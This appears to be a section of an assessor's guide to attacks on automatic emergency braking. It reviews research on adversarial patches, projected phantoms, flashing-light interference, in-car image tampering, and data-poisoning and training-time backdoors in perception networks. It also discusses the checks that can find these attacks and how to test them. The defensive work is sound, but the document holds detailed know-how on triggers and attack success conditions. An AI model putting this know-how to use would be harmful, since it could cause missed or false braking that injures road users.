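In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) examined the later steps in CARLA, a driving simulator. They computed a pattern for pedestrians' T-shirts meant to make a self-driving car see a stop sign. The car stopped when the pattern covered a full-size sign. On a single pedestrian's T-shirt, the pattern was too small to stop the car in any of ten runs, although it did push the detector towards seeing a stop sign. Two pedestrians who shared the pattern also failed to stop the car when they stood still. When they walked along with the slow-moving car, staying in view for longer, it stopped in up to half of the runs.

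Some attacks work only at distances that matter little for AEB. *PHANTOM* (2025) tested perspective illusions in CARLA, and their effect peaked only when the car was 6 to 8 m away. In the earlier example, AEB on a car travelling at 50 km/h starts braking 16.7 m from an obstacle, so such an illusion would come too late to delay braking, though it might still cause false braking.

### Projected phantoms

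Attackers can sometimes use ordinary pictures instead of computed patterns. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) projected pictures of people and road signs onto surfaces or inserted them into advertisements on a digital screen. They call such a picture a phantom, meaning an object without depth that a driver-assistance system treats as real.

A Tesla Model X with its cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h) slowed to 14 mph (23 km/h) in response to an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road. In another test, Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road after a stop sign appeared in an advertisement for an eighth of a second. Mobileye 630, a driver-warning system, gave false notifications.

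The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should have found nothing where the phantom appeared. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and reacts to an object even if only the camera detects it.

This is weak evidence about today's AEB because the cars are several years old, slowing by 4 mph is far from full emergency braking, and AEB doesn't respond to stop signs.

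The proposed defence, GhostBusters, uses four small networks to check whether an object's light, context, surface and depth look real. Nassi and colleagues report a true positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives. Before such a filter is used for AEB, an assessor would need to know how many real pedestrians it rejects, particularly at night.

### Flashing emergency lights

In 16 documented incidents, Teslas crashed into parked emergency vehicles while Autopilot was engaged. Driver distraction was a primary cause, but in *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the emergency vehicles' flashing lights could also have disrupted the Teslas' camera perception.

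The researchers fitted a car with emergency lights and filmed it with seven commercial systems: a Tesla Model 3, a system from an unnamed manufacturer, and devices from HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing. They had no access to the detectors inside Tesla's cars, so they ran the footage through four open-source detectors. The results therefore apply to the systems' cameras but not their perception software.

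The detectors recognised the car in the Tesla footage with a steady confidence above 0.9 when the lights were off. When the lights were on, the scores fluctuated, and those of three detectors fell below 0.4 at times. In another recording, the scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rate as the lamp flashed. The problem occurred mainly in the dark and depended on the lamp. One detector, Faster R-CNN, rarely lost the car behind blue lights, but with red and blue lights about 20% of its scores were below 0.4.

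At 1.3 flashes a second, each cycle lasts 0.77 s. If the detector failed to detect the car for half of every cycle, each gap would last 0.38 s, just under the 0.43 s by which AEB could be delayed in the earlier example without a collision. The margin would be smaller at higher speeds.

The proposed fix, Caracetamol, first uses a network to remove glare from each image. A copy of the detector, retrained on night-time images with artificial emergency lights, then examines the cleaned image. The original detector still examines the unaltered image, and the software combines the boxes from both detectors. The table compares the original detectors with the glare-removal network and retrained copy on real YouTube footage.

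| Detector | Average confidence | Scores above 0.5 | Scores above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 51% → 100% | 24% → 7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 → 0.81 | 71% → 95% | 28% → 61% |
| SSD | 0.49 → 0.56 | 47% → 56% | 23% → 21% |

The repair's benefit depends on the detector and the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the repaired YOLOv3 branch always detects the car, but at 0.8 it performs worse than the original. For Faster R-CNN, retraining alone raised the average to 0.80, so removing the glare added almost nothing. With YOLOv3, the repair increased processing time from 21 to 26 ms per image on one graphics card, which is a small delay for AEB.

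Feldman and colleagues didn't measure false detections, which usually increase when software combines the bounding boxes from two detectors. Combining detectors to reduce missed braking could therefore cause more false braking.

The researchers also don't claim to have explained the crashes, and note that nobody has established why the cars' radar failed to detect the parked vehicles. NHTSA told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. Tesla replied that its bug bounty programme does not cover adversarial changes to the environment.

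### Altering camera images inside the car

An attacker who has already broken into a car's software can change the camera images directly, which avoids most of the loss in effectiveness that occurs when an attack moves from digital images to the road. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2025, first posted in 2023), Zhou, Chen and colleagues tested this on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to their cars. The attack alters a small area of the image around the vehicle ahead so that the neural network overestimates the vehicle's distance and the cruise control accelerates towards it.

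In the CARLA simulator, the attacked car travelled at 60 mph (97 km/h) and approached a slower vehicle 75 m ahead. Without a driver or other safeguards, the attack caused a collision in all 1,000 runs, while random changes to the same part of the image caused collisions in 0.7%. Zhou and colleagues then added a simulated driver, limits on acceleration, and AEB modelled on UN R152.

| AEB arrangement | Runs that ended in a collision |
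|---|---|
| Switched off | 82.6% |
| Uses the same altered images as the cruise control | 82.6% |
| Has its own camera with unaltered images | 48.7% |

AEB that relied on the altered images gave no protection. AEB with its own camera intervened in every run but failed to prevent nearly half of the collisions. Zhou and colleagues attribute these collisions to the gradual effect of the attack, which delayed AEB until too little time remained to avoid them.

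The 48.7% figure is hard to interpret because the published AEB formulas don't fit the scenarios. Under the formulas, AEB brakes at 90% force when the time to collision falls below v/2.8, where v is the car's speed in m/s. This threshold is 9.6 s at 97 km/h. In one scenario, the vehicle ahead travels 25 mph more slowly and the time to collision starts at 6.7 s, so AEB should brake immediately. The simulated system probably worked differently, so an assessor should repeat the experiment with the settings of the AEB under test.

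On a real, parked Lexus with OpenPilot, the attack increased the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead by about 16 m on average. In a final test, the Lexus drove into a mock car made of plastic pipe and a photograph, although its AEB was active. Without the attack, the cruise control kept a safe distance, so AEB never had to act. It is therefore unclear whether AEB would have braked for the mock car at all, especially since plastic reflects radar poorly. A run with the cruise control off and no attack would have settled this.

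### How far laboratory success carried over to cars on sale

The most systematic tests on production cars have been of traffic-sign recognition, which reads signs with a camera and displays them to the driver. This is a different function from AEB.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published methods for computing stickers that hide a sign from a detector. Because the cars' own networks are secret, they computed the stickers using two publicly available networks. They drove each car past stop signs and 25 mph signs at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunny weather, with three runs for each combination.

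Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two hid the stop sign from the same car in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which also tested the methods on unfamiliar networks. Three failed runs can't rule out a true success rate as high as 63% for a single combination, but the 84 failed runs together are strong evidence that the published success rates don't apply to these cars.

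Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason. Three of the cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed it, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, but it only has to work once to create a false one.

Their results don't fit this explanation well. No sticker worked on the car that had no memory of signs, and the only car on which the stickers did work had such a memory. Differences between the public networks and the ones in the cars may matter more.

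They are still right that an attack's success rate per frame can differ greatly from its success rate per approach. Suppose a car has five separate chances to recognise a sign, and an attack has an 80% probability of succeeding at each. If the chances are independent, the attack hides a real sign, which requires all five successes, in 0.8⁵ = 33% of approaches. It creates a false sign, which requires only one success, in 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%. When they applied this reasoning to one of the hiding methods, its average success rate of 56.8% per frame became 6.6% per approach. The lower figure may understate the danger, because successes within an approach are rarely independent. A pattern that works at 20 m in a certain light may well work at 15 m too.

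AEB can't use the same kind of memory, because a pedestrian may have moved since the camera last detected them. UC Irvine (2025), where the sign study took place, lists unintended emergency braking as a possible effect of such attacks, but the tests only recorded which signs the cars displayed.

### What tests of production AEB cover

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have exposed production cars to deceptive images or lights and recorded whether their AEB braked. The closest evidence comes from a test of pedestrian clothing. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American Automobile Association (AAA), reports that current cars avoided 60% of night-time collisions with a pedestrian dummy, up from 0% in 2019. AAA drove 2024 and 2025 model-year cars at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy crossing the road, first in ordinary clothes and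 then in high-visibility clothing.

By day, the high-visibility clothing did not worsen detection and sometimes improved it. At night, its effect depended on the car and ranged from better collision avoidance to a complete loss of detection. An assessor who tested a deceptive jacket at night without also testing an ordinary reflective one could blame the pattern for a failure that the reflective material would have caused on its own.

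### Whether tracking and sensor fusion blunt these attacks

A whole vehicle is probably harder to deceive than its detector alone. The patterned T-shirts stopped the simulated car only when they stayed in view long enough, and in Zhou and colleagues' simulation, an independent camera prevented some of the collisions.

Other results suggest that tracking is unreliable protection. Feldman and colleagues added three tracking programs to a detector, and none compensated for the flashing lights. They judged this by the confidence scores, however, and a braking system might still have kept the car's predicted position through each gap in detection. Tracking may not help against a brief phantom either. A camera that takes 36 images a second, like the one in the Tesla Model 3, would capture a sign shown for an eighth of a second in four or five images, enough to pass a rule that requires three detections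 in a row.

Sensor fusion can also pass on part of one sensor's error. When Zhou and colleagues combined radar with the altered camera images, the car still crashed. They point out that fusion often produces a weighted average. If the camera overestimates a distance by 16 m, the radar is correct, and both have equal weight, the combined estimate is 8 m too long. In the earlier example, AEB would start braking 8.7 m from the obstacle instead of 16.7 m, and the car would hit it at about 22 km/h. A system that detected the disagreement and used the shorter distance would avoid this collision but would brake more often for phantoms.

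An assessor therefore shouldn't lower a risk rating just because a car has several sensors. The manufacturer should explain what the car does when their readings conflict, and the assessor should test for both false and missed braking. The false-braking test needs a picture of a pedestrian with nothing behind it for the radar to detect. The missed-braking test needs a soft target that reflects radar like a person and carries the deceptive pattern. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) compares further safeguards against such patterns.

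### Choosing conditions and counting approaches

The assessor should first test many patterns digitally on the car's own detection network, then print or project the most effective ones for the track. This network is the relevant one because an attacker could buy the same car model and study it. Wang and colleagues found that one hiding method succeeded in 87% of frames against the network they had computed it for, but in only 39% against others. If a pattern has an unexpectedly strong effect on one version of the network, the assessor should also check that version for a backdoor.

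The assessor should do more runs in darkness than in daylight, because PaniCar's effect was strongest at night, AAA found the greatest differences between cars then, and UN R152 has no separate night test. The assessor should also vary the pattern's size, angle and time in view, and start each run well before the normal braking point.

Each test should include several kinds of control:

| Run | What it reveals |
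|---|---|
| Same scene without the image or light | how often AEB fails or brakes wrongly anyway |
| Random pattern of the same size and brightness | whether the computed pattern matters or any bright object would do |
| Ordinary confusing scene, such as a poster of a person, reflective clothing or a real emergency vehicle | whether the car has a general weakness that needs no attacker |
| Real obstacle after a phantom | whether the car still brakes when it should |

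Harmless scenes need enough runs to give a reliable rate. The three that Akula and colleagues staged for their golf cart were too few.

For each approach, the assessor should record whether AEB braked, when it started, and the longest continuous period in which the detector was wrong. The share of wrong frames is a poor substitute because the same share can affect braking differently. For example, if a camera takes 30 images a second during a two-second approach, an attack that hides the obstacle in 18 of the 60 images has a per-frame success rate of 30%. Tracking can probably bridge the gaps if those 18 frames are scattered, but if they are consecutive and begin at the normal braking point, AEB starts braking 0.6 s late and the car in the earlier example hits the obstacle at about 24 km/h.

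Twenty approaches with 60 frames each produce 1,200 frames, but frames from the same approach share the same light, road and pattern. The assessor should therefore calculate the uncertainty from 20 trials.

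## Checking learned components for poisoned data, hidden triggers and tampering

An assessor can test how vulnerable a detection network is to adversarial patches by attacking the finished network. A backdoor is harder to find because only the person who planted it knows what activates it. The assessor therefore also has to examine how the manufacturer and its suppliers built the network, starting with the recordings they used to train it.

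### Where someone could corrupt a model

The table lists who could interfere with a perception model at each stage and what evidence would help to show that interference. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code.

| Stage | Who could corrupt the model | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | people who place objects where recording cars drive, publishers of outside datasets | place, date, vehicle and hash for each recording |
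| Labelling | a labelling contractor or its staff | a record of who made or changed each label, and a second labelling of a random sample |
| Training | engineers, cloud providers, publishers of pretrained weights | reviewed training code, logs, the source of the starting weights |
| Supplier delivery | supplier staff, or anyone who can replace the file in transit | the supplier's signature and the hash of the version it tested |
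| Compression | whoever runs or supplies the conversion tool | both versions' hashes and their outputs on the same images |
| Installation | factory staff, or intruders on the factory's software server | the hash read back from the car's control unit |
| Update | anyone with access to the update server or signing key | the same evidence for each new version, with a list of changed data |

Sources disagree about whether data is realistically at risk of being poisoned during labelling. Han, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, point out that developers commonly pay outside companies to label their data, and that such a company could easily poison it. Parsons and Li (2026), in *MIRAGE*, consider this unrealistic because carmakers either keep tight control of labelling or review labels supplied by others. The risk probably varies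 between suppliers, so the assessor should ask who labelled the data and who checked the labels.

Reviewers can miss poisoned images if they inspect them only at full size, because training software usually shrinks images before passing them to the network. Han, Xu and colleagues made images that looked normal and correctly labelled at full size but became a different road scene containing a trigger when shrunk. Reviewers should therefore inspect images as the network receives them.

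Training may take place outside the supplier's control. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often use outside training services, cloud computers or pretrained weights, which come from a network that someone else has trained.

Engineers often compress a network by storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs fast enough on the car's computer. This step is easy to overlook, but it produces a new file that the original signature doesn't cover. The compressed model may also behave slightly differently, so testing only the uncompressed one is not enough.

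### One model trained towards two goals

Training adjusts a model's weights θ to reduce the loss L, the same measure of error in the output f as in the formula for adversarial patches. A backdoor gives the model a second goal, so the loss has two parts:

minimise over θ: Σ L(f(x), y) + λ Σ L(f(x′), y′)

The first sum covers clean scenes x with correct answers y. The second covers scenes x′ that contain the trigger, with the answer y′ the attacker wants, such as "no pedestrian". The factor λ sets the weight of the second sum.

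Suppose 990 training images show pedestrians with correct labels, and 10 more show a pedestrian beside a particular object, with the pedestrian's label removed. A model that finds every pedestrian contradicts the labels on those 10 images, but a model that learns to ignore pedestrians beside that object can match the labels on all 1,000. An attacker who can only change data relies on the developer's training to find this solution, while one who controls the training can also raise λ or rewrite the loss.

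Researchers measure the first goal with clean accuracy, the model's performance on scenes without the trigger. For detectors, they usually report it as mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 for how well the detector finds, locates and classifies objects. They measure the second goal with the attack success rate, the share of triggered objects for which the model gives the attacker's output.

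An attack with a high success rate would not always make AEB fail. Dunnett and colleagues tested an older attack that makes a detector report the wrong kind of object. On one detector it succeeded for 99.5% of triggered objects, but in 75.9% of cases the detector also reported the correct object in a second box. AEB might well brake for that box. It might also brake for a pedestrian labelled as a car, since both are obstacles. An assessor should therefore record whether the obstacle disappeared or its reported position or speed changed enough to affect braking.

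### Attacks that only poison data

In their Mirage attack, Parsons and Li added a cluster of artificial lidar points to cars in only 16 of 3,260 training scenes (0.5%) and left every label correct. The PointPillars detector learned to associate the cluster with cars. When they added the cluster to pedestrians and cyclists, the detector missed the person and reported a car nearby in 73% of cases (63% for pedestrians, 83% for cyclists). In another 26%, it missed the person and reported no car in their place.

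When a random cluster of points was used in the same way during training and testing, the detector misclassified the person in 42% of cases and missed the person entirely in the other 58%. The misses matter most for AEB, but the experiment doesn't show how many of them the backdoor caused. Parsons and Li report no test of an unpoisoned detector on the altered scenes, and a dense cloud of extra points around a pedestrian might confuse any detector.

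There is a similar gap in the result for clean accuracy, which fell by 6.1 points to 57.5. The paper attributes nearly all of the drop to the additional training, because the model with the random cluster lost 7.7 points. But that model was also trained on poisoned data, so separating the effect of the poisoning from that of the additional training would require a model retrained only on clean data. A developer who compared the new model with the old one would probably notice the six-point drop.

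The attack was also less successful on a second detector, SECOND. With 10% of the data poisoned and looser criteria for success, the designed cluster caused misclassification in 47.5% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the random cluster. The designed cluster did better only when the detector had to be at least 50% confident, at 25.5% against 8%. All these results come from a single training run for each model.

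The attacker in this experiment never sees the detector and can't change labels, but does have 600 scenes from the detector's training dataset. Parsons and Li imagine someone who places an object in public and waits for cars to record it as they drive past. This could be difficult at a carmaker's scale. If the carmaker trained on a million scenes and the attack still required 0.5% of them, the object would have to appear in 5,000.

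Poisoning one sensor's data can also affect a system that combines several. *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) altered only camera images and labels to attack three detectors that use both cameras and lidar. Fusion gave uneven protection against older camera attacks. Three of these attacks succeeded in only 5% to 8% of cases on one detector, because few of the trigger's pixels coincided with lidar points, but two of the three succeeded in more than 90% of cases on another.

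BadFusion places its trigger where lidar points are dense. With 15% of the training data poisoned, it shrank the box around a car in 90.5% to 95.3% of cases, though a smaller box might not stop AEB from braking. Versions that made the car disappear succeeded in 90% and 95% of cases on the one detector for which results are available.

In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) poisoned lidar data and labels without access to the model or its training. They chose a trigger material that reflects laser light consistently and modelled its reflections when creating the poisoned data. They report a 93.5% success rate using lidar and camera data they collected outdoors.

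Camera detectors seem harder to attack through data alone. Dunnett and colleagues compared several methods for making objects disappear and concluded that data poisoning is "unreliable" for this purpose. On photographs of real traffic signs with a trigger attached, the methods hid 0.5% to 72% of the signs, depending largely on the detector. Poisoning more of the data either didn't help or noticeably reduced accuracy on clean images.

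### Attacks that control the training

Dunnett and colleagues therefore gave their own attacker control over training. Their attack, BadDet+, adds a penalty to the loss whenever the detector confidently recognises an object that carries the trigger. It hid 93% to 98% of traffic signs when the triggers were digital and in fixed positions, but only 60% to 85% in the photographs with real triggers.

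*Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor meant to disable detection across the whole image rather than hide one object. Here too, the attacker controls the training. One version makes the detector treat everything as background. With the trigger in view, the backdoored Faster R-CNN scored an mAP of 6.6, compared with 33.2 for the same detector without a backdoor. On clean images, the backdoor lowered the score by only 1.4 points, which normal testing might not reveal.

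The other version floods the detector with false boxes, which reduced the mAP to 0.4. This might cause false braking, but it could also delay necessary braking, because the software must compare all the boxes to remove duplicates. On one graphics card, the YOLOv5 detector's processing time rose from 5.1 to 114.3 ms per image. Three consecutive detections would then take at least 0.34 s, most of the 0.43 s margin in the earlier braking example. A car's computer may respond differently, so the assessor should measure its longest processing time and check what AEB does when a result arrives late.

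### Whether triggers work on the road

Distance, angle and light affect a trigger much as they affect an adversarial patch. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found that moving a fixed trigger by two or three pixels reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%, although this was a fairly large shift because the images were only 32 pixels wide. Varying the trigger's position and size during training made the attack much more robust, and it also worked on printed images photographed from different distances.

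Zhang, Hu and colleagues filmed triggers from 1 to 5 m away. Four fixed patterns activated the backdoor in 27% to 38% of images on average, but in none at 5 m. An everyday object, which the model had learned from many varied pictures, activated it in 75% of images on average and in 40.5% at 5 m. In the earlier example, AEB starts braking 16.7 m from the obstacle, more than three times the longest distance tested.

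Newer attacks try to remove this weakness. *DETOUR* (2026) reports that a household object can activate a backdoor across different positions, sizes and viewpoints. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses the spatial relationship between objects as the trigger, because a visible mark can fail when the lighting or angle changes.

A trigger can even be a traffic situation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis*, simulated a learned driving controller whose backdoor responds to a particular combination of the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. The attacker drives the vehicle ahead, and the backdoor makes the car accelerate into it.

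They calculated the starting conditions from which the attacker could produce this combination just by accelerating and braking. From those conditions, the attacker activated the backdoor in nearly 100% of cases. Inspecting training images would not reveal such a trigger. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could use the same calculation to keep the controller away from dangerous conditions, but developers would need to know the trigger. The attack is relevant to AEB only if the braking decision is learned rather than set by a fixed time-to-collision rule.

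The strongest evidence from real vehicles concerns lane detection. Han, Xu and colleagues poisoned up to 100 of 3,626 training images, using an arrangement of ordinary roadside objects as the trigger. On images containing the trigger, the four models they tested had average errors of 18.5° to 25.7° in predicted direction. With only 20 poisoned images, about 0.6% of the data, the average errors were still 15.8° to 24.6°. They also tested the attack on two research vehicles, and one turned the wrong way and hit roadside trees.

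| Attack | What the attacker can change | Test with a real trigger | Test on a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage | lidar data, but not labels | no | no |
| BadFusion | camera images and labels | no | no |
| MOBA | lidar data and labels | yes, outdoor recordings | no |
| BadDet+ | data, labels and training | yes, photographs of signs | no |
| Detector Collapse | data and training | yes, filmed from 1 to 5 m | no |
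| Lane-detection attack | images, with or without labels | yes | yes, two research vehicles |

None of these experiments involved a production AEB unit. They show that backdoors can work in the kinds of network that AEB may use, but not how often a car would fail to brake when a backdoor was triggered.

### Why approval tests can't rule out a backdoor

Approval tests measure performance on clean scenes, and a competent attacker makes sure the model performs well on those. If AEB passes 1,000 representative clean runs without a failure, its failure rate in such scenes is below 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Its failure rate in scenes with the attacker's trigger could still be 100%, because none of the runs contained the trigger.

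Adding more runs hardly helps. If the trigger appeared by chance in one scene in a million, 1,000 runs would have about a 0.1% chance of including it. A systematic search on a track also soon becomes impractical, because testing 5,000 everyday objects in ten positions and at four distances would take 200,000 runs. An assessor could try many of these combinations digitally, but would still miss a trigger that is an unlisted object or a relationship between objects.

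### What the available checks can find

Some checks examine how the supplier made the model, while others look for signs of a backdoor in the finished network.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | What the supplier must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | data of unknown origin, unexplained changes to labels | objects placed in real scenes before recording | records for every recording and label |
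| Signed build | changes to the file after signing | anything that happened before signing | the signature and a list of who can sign |
| Repeated training | tampering with the original training run | poisoned data used in both runs | data, code, settings and starting weights |
| Trigger reconstruction | small, fixed triggers | natural objects, traffic situations | usually the model's weights |
| Activation analysis | training examples that the network processes unusually | poisoned objects hidden among many clean ones | weights and training data |
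| Fine-tuning | weakens some backdoors without identifying them | backdoors that survive further training | weights and trusted clean data |
| Independently trained model | suspicious labels, scenes where the models disagree | triggers absent from the scenes compared | training data and a way to run the model |

Provenance records let investigators trace suspicious data to its source once someone has noticed it. Random inspection works well against heavy poisoning. If 15% of scenes are poisoned, as in BadFusion, a reviewer who inspects 19 random scenes has a 95% chance of seeing at least one that is poisoned. For the same chance with Mirage, which poisoned 16 scenes out of 3,260, the reviewer would need to inspect about 560. The reviewer would also have to recognise a poisoned scene in which the label was correct and the only oddity was an extra cluster of points on a car.

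A valid signature proves that the model file hasn't changed since someone with the key signed it, but not that the model was trained on clean data. If a contractor has poisoned the training labels, the supplier will sign the backdoored model without knowing. Checking the file's hash when the car starts has the same limit.

Repeating the training can help against attacks that a signature can't detect, such as BadDet+, which depends on altered training code. Running reviewed code on trusted computers should produce a model without the backdoor. Training rarely gives the same weights twice, so the assessor would have to compare the models' behaviour rather than their hashes. A large model is expensive to retrain, and poisoned data or starting weights would carry over into the second run.

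Trigger reconstruction searches for the smallest pattern that makes a network give the same wrong answer on many images. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. In experiments by Li, Zhai and colleagues, one such method, Neural Cleanse, cut the attack success rate from 96–100% to at most 1.4%, but those networks assigned each image to one of ten classes. Han, Xu and colleagues could not apply the method to lane detection, which has no such classes, and Parsons and Li think it is unsuitable for lidar detectors.

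Dunnett and colleagues cite newer reconstruction methods for object detectors but did not test them against BadDet+. Finding a pattern with these methods also doesn't prove that a network has a hidden trigger, because an adversarial patch can make a clean network give the same wrong answer on many images. The assessor should therefore also run the search on a trusted model and compare the sizes of the patterns.

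Activation analysis compares the signals inside the network for different training examples, since poisoned examples may form a separate group. Parsons and Li expect it to work poorly on driving scenes, where one poisoned object contributes little to the overall signal, but they didn't test this. Dunnett and colleagues also describe a method that changes an image's background and checks the detector's output for objects whose confidence scores stay unusually steady. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes examining the predictions before the software removes duplicate boxes. Such methods need a scene containing the trigger, so they may be more useful for monitoring cars on the road than for approval.

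Fine-tuning means training the model further on trusted data to try to remove the backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 50 or 100 clean images, and in most cases the attack still hid more than 40% of triggered objects. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning only partly repaired their model. A carmaker could use far more clean data, but these experiments don't show how well that would work. The carmaker would also have to repeat its safety tests after fine-tuning, because the model would have changed.

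A related method, fine-pruning, first removes parts of the network that clean images hardly activate. It reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in five of the six cases that Li, Zhai and colleagues tested, but it failed against the lane-detection backdoor. Flipping or shrinking each image before classification also stopped most of Li, Zhai and colleagues' fixed triggers, until the researchers trained the backdoor with flipped and shrunken images. An assessor shouldn't accept results from small image classifiers as evidence about a driving system.

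An independently trained model is most useful for checking the training data, because in a data-poisoning attack some training scenes contain the trigger. If the independent model detects a pedestrian where the supplier has labelled none, a person should look at the scene. This check could expose the poisoned scenes in BadFusion, which have false labels, but would miss those in Mirage, because their labels are correct. The independent model must have different data, labels and starting weights from the supplier's model, or it may contain the same backdoor.

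The assessor can also run both models on new recordings, but ordinary disagreements will greatly outnumber suspicious ones. If the models disagree on 1% of a million scenes, someone has to review 10,000 cases. Starting with cases where only the supplier's model misses a nearby obstacle would make the review more manageable.

### Whether attackers have easier options

Someone with enough access to plant a backdoor may have simpler ways to disable AEB. An engineer at the supplier could raise the braking threshold or insert a fault into an update. A backdoor takes more patience because it has to survive later retraining and someone must bring the trigger to the right place. A person at the roadside could try an adversarial patch without access to the supplier.

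This argument is convincing when the attacker is an insider who can change the braking software and only wants AEB to fail. It is weaker for a labelling contractor, who can alter the data but not the software. A backdoor also suits an attacker who wants to avoid discovery, because a raised threshold would probably show up in routine tests.

In the threat analysis's points method, the attacker's position greatly affects the risk rating. Suppose a labelling contractor needs a month (4 points), expert skill (6), restricted knowledge (3), an easy window of opportunity (1) and standard equipment (0). The total of 14 gives Medium feasibility and, if the impact is severe, a risk of 4. An outsider trying to get poisoned scenes into the same dataset might need six months (17) and face a difficult window of opportunity (10). With the other scores unchanged, the total is 36, which gives Very low feasibility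 and a risk of 1.

In its rating, the contractor assumes that poisoned data alone can reliably hide an obstacle from the car's detector, but the camera experiments don't support this assumption. An assessor can therefore reasonably prioritize controls that also prevent simpler sabotage, such as restricting who can change labels, reviewing the training code and protecting the signing keys. Searching for triggers is most worthwhile when a supplier uses outside data or pretrained weights and can't show where they came from.

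## Measuring whether an attack leads to a collision

To judge how dangerous a false radar echo, a deceptive image or a backdoor is, an assessor must measure how often it causes a collision that the car would otherwise have avoided, how fast the car is going when it hits, and how often the car brakes hard unnecessarily.

### Why the car's reaction must feed back into the test

In an open-loop test, an assessor might add a phantom object to the sensor data from a recorded drive. If AEB requests full braking, the recording carries on as before, so the next image still shows the road from a car travelling at 50 km/h. In a closed-loop test, the brake request slows the car, so the next sensor data come from a different position and a lower speed. The time to collision also changes, so AEB may brake harder or release the brakes.

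An attack that hides a pedestrian from the detector may not cause a collision, because the pedestrian looks larger as the car gets closer and the detector may recover in time. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) describes closed-loop tests of representative attacks that hide objects from a detector. None caused a collision or a traffic violation until the researchers redesigned the attacks to account for the whole driving system. An assessor should therefore try to adapt a failed attack to the vehicle before lowering the attack's risk rating.

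*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tests attacks on cars that share what their sensors detect, first by replaying recorded drives and then in the CARLA simulator, where the car could react. In the simulator, false data that made a vehicle in the next lane appear to be in the car's own lane caused false braking on 9 of 12 clear roads. False data that made a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the car's lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst case, the car was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 s left before impact.

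The false braking reduced the car's speed by an average of 11.7 km/h within a second, a deceleration of about 3.3 m/s². That is well below full emergency braking, but it exceeds the limit of about 2.5 m/s² in the US false-braking tests. A replayed recording could show that the software requested braking, but not how much speed the car lost.

### What simulation, hardware and track tests can show

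An assessor can use a simulator, a test rig or a track to run a closed-loop test, in which the car's braking affects what its sensors detect next. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a real control unit controls a simulated car. The rig sends the unit sensor data or CAN messages, receives its brake request, calculates how the car moves and sends new data.

| Method | What is real | What it shows best | What it leaves open |
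|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | at most the software | which of thousands of variations lead to a collision | whether the attack works on a real sensor, and real timing |
| Hardware in the loop | control unit and its software | delays, overload and the handling of false messages | tyre grip, brake response and usually the sensors |
| Track | the whole car | whether the complete chain from attack to braking works | rare conditions, high-speed impacts and dense traffic |

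*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) measured how well simulated results carried over to a test track. In the scenario, a self-driving car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road and hesitated. The researchers simulated 1,294 variations, 2% of which brought the car too close to the pedestrian, then ran seven of them on the track.

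The two variations that had failed in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs, including one collision. The five that had been safe in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 track runs, and the exception was a near miss. In five track runs of the same variation, the closest distance between the car and the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m, so a single run can easily be misleading.

Eight people needed half a day to set up the track tests and another half day for about 25 runs, so choosing the cases in simulation saves a lot of track time. But this experiment did not include any attacks on the car, and simulation may predict those less well because the simulator also has to reproduce how a sensor responds to a false signal. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware because attacks that cause high misdetection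 rates do not always change how a vehicle drives.

### A child runs out from behind parked cars

In *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Controls and Emergency Braking Systems* (2024), Berdich and Groza traced the effects of false CAN messages through to the injuries they could cause, using a closed-loop simulation in which a child runs into the road from behind two parked cars.

The simulated AEB comes from the software company MathWorks. *Autonomous Emergency Braking with Sensor Fusion*, the company's description of the system, says that it compares the time to collision with the stopping time v/a, where v is the car's speed and a is the deceleration. To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car only needs to start braking when the time to collision is v/(2a), because its average speed while braking is half its initial speed. The controller therefore has a generous margin if it detects an obstacle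 early, but the parked cars hide the child until late. In MathWorks' run without an attack, the system detects the child at 2.3 s, starts partial braking at 2.4 s and stops the car at 3.9 s, about 2.4 m from the child.

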